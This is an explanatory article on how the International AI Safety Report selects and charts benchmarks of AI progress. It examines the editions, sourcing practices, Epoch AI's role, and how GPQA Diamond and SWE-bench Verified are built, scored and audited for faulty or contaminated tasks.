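# How the International AI Safety Report selects benchmarks and charts AI progress

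## What is the International AI Safety Report, and where does it show test results?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific review of general-purpose AI, written for governments. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and states might manage those risks. "General-purpose AI" means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs the project. The report uses a handful of charts of test results to support its account of how fast AI is improving.

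### Origin, authors and reviewers

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, traces the project to the first AI Safety Summit, where representatives of governments, universities, companies and civil society met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The nations present agreed to support an international report on the safety of advanced AI. The British government has done much of the administrative work since then. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes the full editions. The British government also agreed that the scientists would have complete independence over the text.

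According to the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people drafts the report under the Chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers take in comments "where appropriate" and keep full discretion over the content, so a government's nominee can object to a chart but cannot veto it.

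The panel is usually described as representing "over 30 countries and international organisations". The 2026 list names 29 countries plus the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The 2025 panel had nominees from 30 countries, including an official of the US Department of Commerce. The United States is missing from the 2026 list, although developers there build most of the leading models. The acknowledgements do list the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as reviewers, so some of the firms whose products the charts rank also commented on the draft. The writing group includes a researcher from Epoch AI, which supplied the data for the main score chart, though neither this nor the companies' role as reviewers discredits the charts.

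The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research, so the scores in its charts come from tests run by other people. It makes no policy recommendations. In the 2025 Report, Bengio writes that the aim is to be highly relevant to policy without being prescriptive, and he leaves it to policymakers to weigh opportunities against risks. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or of any government that supported it.

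### Editions and cut-off dates

The series began with the Interim Report of May 2024, which the organisers presented at a second summit in Seoul. The 2025 Report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. By the autumn, its team had concluded that one volume a year was too slow. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the team said it would publish shorter "Key Updates" between editions, and noted that reasoning models had gone from a recent novelty to everyday infrastructure since the 2025 Report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, to 15 October 2025 (*First key update*, 2025), and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, to 25 November 2025 (*Second key update*, 2025). The 2026 Report came out on 3 February 2026, in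 time for a summit in India later that month, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

No later edition or Key Update had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026. The International AI Safety Report is easy to confuse with the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is dated 1 July 2026 and was that panel's first output (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, but it is a separate body with a wider brief that includes human rights, culture and child safety. The 2026 Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities partly to complement the UN panel's work.

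Each full edition has a cut-off date for evidence. The 2025 Report considered work published before 5 December 2024, and the 2026 Report considered work published before December 2025. After the first cut-off but before the 2025 Report was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which beat every previous model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio discussed these results in a Chair's note at the front of the Report, which has its own chart. He wrote that on one of the tests, o3 had achieved something that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. The main text did not change, but footnotes in the summary and the capability chapter refer readers to the note.

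The 2026 Report contains no such note. It acknowledges that reviews of AI capabilities, including its own, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". In December 2026, the newest evidence in the latest full edition is a year old.

### Where the capability evidence sits

The 2026 Report puts most of its test results in Chapter 1, "Background on general-purpose AI". Section 1.2, on current capabilities, has the main chart of benchmark scores and a smaller one on the effect of extra computing power. It also has a table of what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do, which is not based on scores. The list of limitations after the table draws on both expert opinion and scores.

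Section 1.3 looks ahead to 2030. It discusses computing power, algorithms and data, sets out forecasts and four scenarios, and contains the chart of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The section ends with a technical supplement, mostly about training data, energy and chips. The last part of the supplement, "Understanding current hard benchmarks", explains how researchers built the time-horizon measure and an advanced mathematics test. The main text, where the chart appears, does not include this explanation.

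Chapter 2 presents tests of particular dangers, such as an AI system's ability to find flaws in software, under the relevant risk. The 2025 Report has much the same layout, except for the late chart in the Chair's note. Its section 1.2 covers current capabilities and section 1.3 covers future ones.

### What counts as a good source

AI research moves faster than journals do, and Bengio acknowledges in the 2025 Report that not all its sources have gone through peer review. It commits itself to citing only high-quality work and gives six indicators of quality:

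- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them critically.
- It is open about the limits of those methods.
- It has influenced the scientific community.

These six points are indicators, and a source doesn't have to meet a set number of them. They suit research papers better than product launches. For example, the 2025 Report repeats Anthropic's statement that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet system answered over 90% of questions correctly on three benchmarks of documents, charts and science diagrams. A company's announcement of its own scores probably wouldn't satisfy all six points, but it may be the only evidence available for a new model.

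The 2026 Report marks this kind of source with an asterisk beside the reference number, in both the text and the reference list. Bengio and colleagues use the mark for "industry-affiliated references", meaning that a for-profit AI company published the paper or more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. For example, section 1.2 cites a source for leading models scoring above 80% on graduate-level science questions, and that reference has an asterisk because it is Google DeepMind's report on its own Gemini 2.5 models. The main score chart cites Epoch AI, and that reference has no asterisk. The asterisk indicates only affiliation and is not a judgment of quality. A paper with exactly half its authors at for-profit AI companies gets no asterisk unless such a company published it.

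### How a test becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or faults in a piece of software. In a run, the tester gives the system each task in turn, collects the answers and applies the rule, for example by comparing a chosen option with the answer key or by checking whether repaired code now works. The usual result is the share of tasks solved:

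score = 100 × (tasks solved ÷ tasks set)

A system that solves 140 tasks out of 200 scores 70%. Quoted by itself, that percentage is a headline score, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how well random guessing and people would do. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Bengio reports that GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, only slightly better than random guessing. By September 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o1 had reached 70%, level with people who have a doctorate in each question's subject. The score of human specialists on the same benchmark is called the expert baseline.

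A test score depends on the model, but also on which examples the test includes, how the instructions are worded and what the tester allows the model to use. Much of the recent progress in the charts has come from changes in what testers allow models to use.

One such change is the reasoning system, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and argued for that answer at length. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, then answered "a coffee bean". The effect on scores can be very large. In the 2025 Report, the reasoning system o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International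 Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released earlier in the same year as o1.

Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. The 2026 Report mostly calls it "inference-time" compute. A tester can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or by collecting many answers and choosing among them. In two studies that Bengio cites, capabilities rose roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute. For example, if a tenfold increase adds ten points to a score, the next ten points need another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original amount. This pattern can't continue indefinitely for percentage scores, because they can't exceed 100. Two scores for the same model may therefore differ because one tester used more test-time compute.

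A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. A simple scaffold might add only a calculator, while a more complex one can split a job into smaller goals and assign them to copies of the model. Scaffolds turn a model that answers questions into an AI agent, a system that plans and acts on a computer with little human oversight. In one study of 77 tasks, leading models with an agent scaffold succeeded on nearly 40%, about the same rate as people given 30 minutes per task. This result measures the model and scaffold together. Scaffolding is one way to enhance a model after its initial training. A review of 16 such methods found that they generally needed less than 1% of the computing power used in that training, and improved the model about as much as five times more training resources would have.

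Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, so outsiders have no simple way to correct for it. Some test designers respond by keeping their questions unpublished.

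### The "evaluation gap"

According to the 2026 Report, pre-release tests, including benchmarks, often overstate how useful a system is in practice because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. The Report calls this problem the "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into the code's documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Another study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. That figure applies to the tools of the time and is little guide to those of late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is the more lasting finding, because it means that users' impressions cannot simply replace a better test.

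In the 2025 Report, Bengio warns that tests may also underestimate a system, because a more skilful prompt, further training or a better scaffold can bring out abilities that the original tester did not find. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot do something, which matters most when the ability is dangerous.

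## Which benchmarks has each edition charted, and on what grounds?

The capability chapters of the Interim Report, the 2025 Report, the First Key Update and the 2026 Report together contain 13 charts showing what AI systems can do, and the Chair's note of January 2025 contains one more. The selection of benchmarks changed a great deal between May 2024 and February 2026. The GPQA science test appears in charts in all three longer publications, while other tests appear in a chart only once.

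The table lists all 14 charts, not counting charts of inputs, such as computing power, and a chart of company revenue. Most of the recent scores come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, supplied the scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Other data come from research papers. Kiela and colleagues (2021) compiled results on older tests, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of computing power used in training. Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents and human engineers the same research tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) varied test-time compute, and Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured time horizons.

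| Edition | Figure | What it plots | Period | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | 2 | MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (photographs), Switchboard (speech), SQuAD and GLUE (language), MMLU (exam questions), BIG-Bench (mixed tasks), GPQA (science) and MATH (mathematics), with human performance | 1998–2024 | An earlier compilation for the older tests; research papers for newer ones |
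| Interim Report | 3 | Error in predicting the next word, against training compute | Undated | A published experiment |
| Interim Report | 4 | BIG-Bench, against model size | Undated | The BIG-Bench paper |
| 2025 Report | 0.1 | Tests including FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning), AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench (software repairs) | June 2023–December 2024 | AI developers, test designers and Epoch AI |
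| 2025 Report | 1.3 | GPQA Diamond | June 2023–September 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 Report | 1.4 | Tests including MNIST, ImageNet, Switchboard, SQuAD, GLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA, with human performance | 1998–2024 | Kiela and colleagues; research papers for newer tests |
| 2025 Report | 1.5 | Words generated per dollar at a fixed MMLU score | 2022–2024 | Developers' papers and price lists |
| 2025 Report | 1.6 | Error in predicting the next word, against training compute | Undated | Hoffmann and colleagues |
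| 2025 Report | 1.9 | AI research engineering by agents and human experts, by time allowed | Agents released in 2024 | Wijk and colleagues |
| First Key Update | 1 | Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2024–August 2025 | Scale AI |
| First Key Update | 2 | SWE-bench Verified | Less than a year, to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 Report | 1.4 | SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond | April 2023–November 2025 | Epoch AI |
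| 2026 Report | 1.5 | AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, against test-time compute | One model, 2025 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| 2026 Report | 1.7 | Time horizon in software engineering, at 80% success | About 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues |

The charts in the 2026 Report are still the newest.

### Which tests stayed, and which disappeared

The Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), covered 26 years in one chart. The chart shows tests of handwriting and speech recognition alongside exam questions, with a black line marking human performance. It illustrates the claim in the accompanying text that, over a decade, AI had matched or beaten average human performance on some benchmarks in several fields, and that the latest language models were continuing that trend.

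The 2025 Report has a later version of this chart, with a warning from Bengio that some of the early results came from systems that were not general-purpose AI. The 2026 Report has no equivalent chart. Its main chart starts in April 2023, and its four tests all cover programming, mathematics or science. The older chart had three dedicated tests of vision and speech, but the series no longer includes any.

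GPQA has appeared in the series the longest. The Interim Report plots it as one line among many, and the 2025 Report gives its hardest version, GPQA Diamond, a separate chart. The First Key Update covers it only in the text, and the 2026 Report charts it twice. SWE-bench first appeared in the Chair's note, and both the First Key Update and the 2026 Report chart a version called SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath was also in the Chair's note. The First Key Update doesn't chart it, but the 2026 Report does. The 2025 Report describes progress on MATH in the text, from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. A year after that, MATH was in the main chart.

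ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has appeared in only one chart, the one in the Chair's note. Bengio had been surprised by o3's result on it, but readers of later editions can't see how newer models score. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) used Humanity's Last Exam for its first chart in October 2025, when the best models could answer about 26% of the questions. The 2026 charts, published less than four months later, leave it out. The capability chapter of the 2026 Report does not explain either omission.

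Some results moved from charts to text. MMLU was in two of the long charts and was also the benchmark used in the 2025 chart of prices, but the 2026 Report gives it only one sentence, reporting that leading models score above 90%. The comparison of AI agents with human engineers also went from a chart to a sentence. Time horizons moved from text to a chart. The First Key Update reported them at a 50% success rate, and the 2026 Report charts them at 80%.

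No edition has charted results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although the First Key Update and the 2026 Report both feature them prominently. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems, which is gold-medal level. An annual contest with six problems provides little data for a trend line. The 2026 Report also describes the systems as specialised for mathematics, and OpenAI had not released its model. These are plausible reasons for leaving the Olympiad out of the charts, but the writers do not give them.

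### The grounds that the writers state

None of the capability chapters states a rule for choosing benchmarks. The six indicators of quality in the 2025 Report are for judging sources and don't determine which benchmarks to chart. Readers have to infer the reasons for each choice from captions and nearby text.

The writers most often give difficulty as their reason for choosing a benchmark. The caption in the Chair's note calls the tests "some of the field's most challenging". In the First Key Update, the caption for Humanity's Last Exam refers to "very challenging questions", and the caption of the main 2026 chart also calls the problems challenging. But these captions describe tests already chosen, and don't explain why the writers preferred these tests to other hard ones.

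Another stated purpose is to show recent change. In the 2025 Report, the caption for GPQA Diamond begins with the rapid gains since the Interim Report. Bengio writes in the foreword to the First Key Update that it concentrates on areas with especially significant changes. According to the main caption in the 2026 Report, MATH "clearly" illustrates how much reasoning systems improved on mathematics. This may be why the report still includes MATH, since a test that models have nearly mastered can still show when and how fast they improved, even if it can't show much further progress.

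The First Key Update gives the most explicit argument for monitoring a particular ability. Bengio and colleagues write that mathematical reasoning is especially important to monitor because it also helps with checking safety-critical software, solving scientific problems and doing AI research. Yet neither of its two charts shows results on a dedicated mathematics test. The 2026 Report includes mathematics tests in its main chart (MATH and FrontierMath) and the next one (AIME 2024), but does not repeat the argument.

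The series also contains possible criteria that the writers did not use to choose the charts. The Interim Report's chapter on assessment lists common faults in benchmarks, including too few examples for sound statistics, wrong labels and a poor match with real tasks. It also notes that the human baseline for ImageNet comes from a single graduate student's annotations, yet the report's main chart includes both ImageNet and the line for human performance. The 2025 Report adds that evaluations should ideally use large, diverse datasets that grow over time, whereas most of the charts in the series use fixed sets of questions.

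The First Key Update charts SWE-bench Verified despite citing evidence that the benchmark is contaminated. In the analysis it cites, models showed up to 35% word-for-word overlap with the benchmark's problems, a sign of memorisation, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. The update also describes LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder test designed to minimise contamination, but does not chart it. Without external tools, the best reasoning model solved 53% of that test's medium problems and none of its hard ones. The 2026 report charts SWE-bench Verified again. Since the First Key Update had already described the contamination, other considerations must have outweighed it in the choice of benchmark.

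### Difficulty, available data and relevance to risk

The International AI Safety Report may have chosen its benchmarks because they were the hardest, because Epoch AI had data for them, or because they were the most relevant to risk. Each reason explains some of the choices in the table.

Difficulty explains why tests enter the charts better than it explains why they stay. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were very hard when they first appeared, and the report presented ARC-AGI the same way. But if difficulty decided which tests stay, Humanity's Last Exam should have outlasted MATH. In the summer of 2025 the best models still failed about three quarters of the Exam's questions, while o1 had nearly mastered MATH by the end of 2024. On difficulty alone, LiveCodeBench Pro would also have been a stronger candidate than SWE-bench Verified.

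Data availability explains the 2026 selection better. The data for all four tests in the main chart come from one Epoch AI source. The data for Humanity's Last Exam came from Scale AI, and the ARC-AGI data probably came from papers by its designer, François Chollet, which the Chair's note cites. Using one source makes a chart quicker to produce and easier to check, and it avoids mixing results from testers with different methods. But Epoch AI presumably collects scores on tests it considers important and difficult, so its data would overlap with a list chosen for difficulty. The writers also had to choose among the tests Epoch AI covered, and data availability doesn't explain that choice.

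OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it when the Chair's note was written, so the note's chart could include only tests on which OpenAI, or someone with early access, had published a score. The company's announcement must therefore have shaped the selection. Developers have an interest in publishing results that look impressive, although these tests were hard and other organisations had designed several of them.

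Relevance to risk explains the choice of fields, but not the choice of every test. Bengio writes in the 2025 Report that measuring capabilities is crucial for assessing risks, and in the Chair's note he links progress in science and programming to the risks of biological and cyber attacks. The 2025 chart of AI research engineering bears on whether AI could speed up its own development, and time horizons bear on how much AI can do without supervision. But relevance to risk doesn't explain the choice of a test of handwritten digits, and multiple-choice physics questions are only distantly related to weapons. In the 2025 Report, Bengio warns policymakers that such tests may not measure abilities in the contexts that matter most for risk, for example when a person uses AI as an aid.

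The writers probably narrowed the fields to programming, mathematics and science because they were concerned about risk and wanted to show recent change. Within those fields, they seem to have preferred hard tests for which someone had already collected scores over time. SWE-bench Verified kept its place despite the contamination, which suggests that the choice often depended on what data was available. This is an inference from 14 charts, and an explanation from the writers of how they chose the tests would be better evidence.

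Another advantage of FrontierMath is that experts have forecast how AI will score on it. In a Forecasting Research Institute study that the 2026 Report cites, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% on the test's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Readers can compare later results with those forecasts if the series continues to report FrontierMath.

### Reliance on Epoch AI

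Epoch AI's role has grown over the series. In the Interim Report it supplied a chart of training compute, but the caption of the main score chart does not name Epoch AI. In the 2025 Report it supplied the GPQA Diamond chart and some of the data in the Chair's note. By 2026 it was the source for three of the five charts in the sections on current and future capabilities: the main score chart and the charts of training compute and company revenue.

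The writing groups of all three longer publications include Epoch AI staff. Tamay Besiroglu contributed to the Interim Report, Besiroglu and Anson Ho to the 2025 Report, and Ho to the 2026 Report. The First Key Update's writing group includes nobody from Epoch AI, but one of its two capability charts uses the organisation's data. Epoch AI also created FrontierMath, so it supplies both the questions and the scores for that test. A mistake or an odd choice at Epoch AI could therefore affect most of the main charts, which include no second set of scores for comparison.

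Reported SWE-bench scores can depend on the source. In the 2025 Report, Bengio wrote that the top system's success rate on "a high-quality subset of SWE-bench" had risen from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August. The First Key Update puts the best models at only about 40% on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, and its chart, which uses data from Epoch AI, starts at 41%. If the "high-quality subset" is SWE-bench Verified, as seems likely, the sources probably counted different systems or used different scaffolds, since the best score is unlikely to have fallen while models were improving. Readers who combine figures from the two publications could easily misjudge the size of the improvement.

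Bengio and colleagues do not present Epoch AI's collection as complete. Their remark in the 2026 Report about "static snapshots" also applies to this collection, and they add that there is "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities". Without an agreed list of capabilities, nobody can easily check whether a set of charts covers the right ones.

### What the charts leave out

None of the charts shows results by language. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues note that most evaluations are only in English and may overestimate what AI can do in other languages. The 2026 Report cites an evaluation in 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. The lack of charted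 results by language is a serious gap in a publication for governments around the world, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. Officials there can tell little from a GPQA Diamond score about how well a system would serve people who use it in Swahili, Hausa or Javanese.

Physical tasks have never had a chart either. The 2026 Report describes robots that can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, yet struggle with unusual objects and unexpected events. It also cites studies in which models did poorly at counting the objects in a scene, and it lists household work among the things that most experts agree AI can't do. But the score charts no longer include a dedicated vision test, so a reader who looks only at those charts sees the subjects in which AI is strongest.

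Open-ended work is harder to score, which may explain why the reports chart so little of it. The First Key Update points out that mathematics benchmarks have clear answers and established methods, whereas people who use mathematics at work often have incomplete information and several valid approaches. The 2025 Report did chart a comparison closer to real work, between AI agents and human experts on open-ended AI research engineering. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, but the humans did better with eight hours or more. The 2026 Report repeats the main finding in a sentence and mentions new benchmarks of economically valuable tasks and remote work, but doesn't chart those benchmarks.

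The charts plot the best scores on the original questions, so they don't show how consistent the systems are when the wording changes. The First Key Update cites a study in which reasoning models' performance dropped by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. In the 2025 Report, Bengio describes a test in which adding irrelevant sentences to simple mathematics problems cut o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5%.

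There is also no chart of how much AI helps the people who use it. According to one study in the 2026 Report, a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will perform together. Measurements of how people perform with AI would help in judging both economic benefits and the risk of misuse. The 2025 Report noted, however, that there were no standardised benchmarks for comparing what people can do with general-purpose AI and with existing technology, and that the details of such tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks were often confidential.

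## What does each charted benchmark ask, and how is it scored?

Since January 2025, the score charts in the International AI Safety Report have relied mainly on seven benchmarks. A score of 30% means something different on each. It is little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, while on FrontierMath it means solving about a hundred problems that typically take a specialist several hours each.

| Benchmark | Items | Form of answer | Score from guessing | Human comparison |
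|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | 25% | Experts: 65% or 74% on the full GPQA set, about 70% in the 2025 Report |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A change to a program's code | Practically 0% | Estimated repair times |
| MATH | 12,500 | A number or expression | Practically 0% | 40% for a doctoral student, 90% for an Olympiad gold medallist |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | An exam for strong secondary-school students |
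| FrontierMath | 338 (350 before June 2026) | A number or other mathematical object | Practically 0% | Hours or days of work per problem |
| ARC-AGI | 100 in the semi-secret set | A grid of coloured squares | Practically 0% | People without special training |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | A short answer, or one of five or more options | Under 5% | No expert score |

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Rein and colleagues (2024) had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 questions with four options each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question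 on average.

GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The answer key is probably right when two specialists independently reach the question writer's answer, and a question probably requires real training in the subject when most non-experts get it wrong even with full web access. Two experts can still agree on a wrong answer, and ten errors in the answer key would limit a perfect system to a score of about 95%.

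A program marks the answers. In the runs by Epoch AI, which supplied the charted scores, the model must finish with the word "Answer" and a letter, and a correct choice in any other format gets no credit. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% for this reason, well below the score expected from guessing. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times and reports the average.

Guessing also makes raw scores look better than they are. Suppose that a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score is then:

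score = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*)

A score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and GPT-4's 33% in June 2023 to knowing about 11%. This is only a rough guide, because real systems can often rule out an option or two. But it shows that the improvement was larger than the rise from 33% to 70% suggests.

### When did AI "match experts" on GPQA?

In the 2025 Report, Bengio says AI matched experts in September 2024, when the o1 preview scored 70%. The original experts' score of 65% would give a similar date, since the preview beat that too. But when Rein and colleagues set aside errors that the experts recognised in retrospect, the experts' score rose to 74%. The o1 preview fell short of that, so by this standard AI matched experts only with later models, at the latest the 2025 models that scored above 80%.

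The 65% and 74% figures come from the full set of GPQA questions, so neither is a proper baseline for GPQA Diamond. Recalculating the original experts' score on the Diamond questions would not help, because a question entered Diamond only if both experts had answered it correctly, and their score would be 100% by definition. A fair comparison needs experts who had no part in the selection. The 2025 Report's figure of roughly 70% probably comes from such a group, which OpenAI recruited when it launched o1. That makes it the best of the three figures, although OpenAI both measured the experts' score and made the model that matched it.

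The date also depends on who tests the model. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Against an expert baseline of 65%, the model would match the experts by Anthropic's figure but trail them by ten points by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in test settings, which developers often don't publish.

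The 2026 Report states that leading models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, so by then the choice of baseline no longer mattered much. This result is good evidence that the models can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in three sciences. It is much weaker evidence that they can do scientific work, where problems don't come with four options, one of them guaranteed to be right.

### SWE-bench Verified: one task from start to finish

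SWE-bench measures whether a system can repair real software. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python software projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a fault reported on the site (an "issue"), and it altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and discarded cases in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

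OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good example from SymPy, a library for algebra:

1. **The issue.** A user reports that a function called `kernS` crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the program tried to use a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. The model receives this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair.
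2. **The code change.** The model has to find the function, work out why `kern` has no value for this input, and edit the code so that the crash no longer happens. It submits the edited lines as a "patch".
3. **The hidden tests.** The tester applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. One of them checks that `kernS` now turns the text into the expression 2*x/(x-1). Others passed before the repair and must still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken something else.

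The model gets credit only if every test passes. In the SymPy example, the new test checks only the result, so any working repair will pass. Finding the code to change is often a large part of the job. The average codebase in the original SWE-bench has 438,000 lines, and the average human repair changes about 33 of them.

Many of the original tasks were less fair than this one. In 2024, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, including as many of the longer tasks as possible.

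### What SWE-bench Verified covers

SWE-bench Verified has no expert baseline score, but its developers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each repair. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports estimates of under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three tasks had an estimate above four hours. The estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers try four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 496.

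The range of work is also narrow. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for nearly half of the tasks, and 87% of tasks are bug fixes. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a system can fix small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects, but it doesn't show that the system can design new software or work out what a client wants from a vague request. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn in the 2026 Report that 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply an ability to build working applications.

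Changing the scaffold alone also shifts the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Testers don't always run the same tasks, either. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs 484 tasks, while OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI expects the 16 tasks it omits to have a negligible effect.

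Epoch AI's upgrade to the scaffold, the software around the models, mattered more. Epoch AI made the change in February 2026 and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. The chart in the 2026 Report ends in November 2025, so it shows results from the older scaffold. Some of the gap between those scores and newer ones comes from the better scaffold.

### Faulty tests and memorised repairs

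Some unfair tasks remained after OpenAI's check. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the benchmark's public ranking could solve. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

A larger audit found more errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

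One of the faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks code. The issue is a request for diagrams that take account of Python's type hints. The hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other function name therefore fails before the tests check its diagrams.

OpenAI found errors in 59.4% of the difficult tasks it audited, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full 500, and it is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest. The 16% is well above the upper estimate by Brand and Denain.

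OpenAI's figure deserves more weight because it is based on more tasks and more reviewers per task. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced a series of benchmark reviews by Epoch AI in October 2026. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. As a control, they reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the approval rate for AI patches by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have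 gone into the real project.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the fault. METR does not treat this result as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also had the maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of those issues. Unfair tests may therefore lower models' scores less than OpenAI's audit suggests, although 27 issues from three projects are a small sample.

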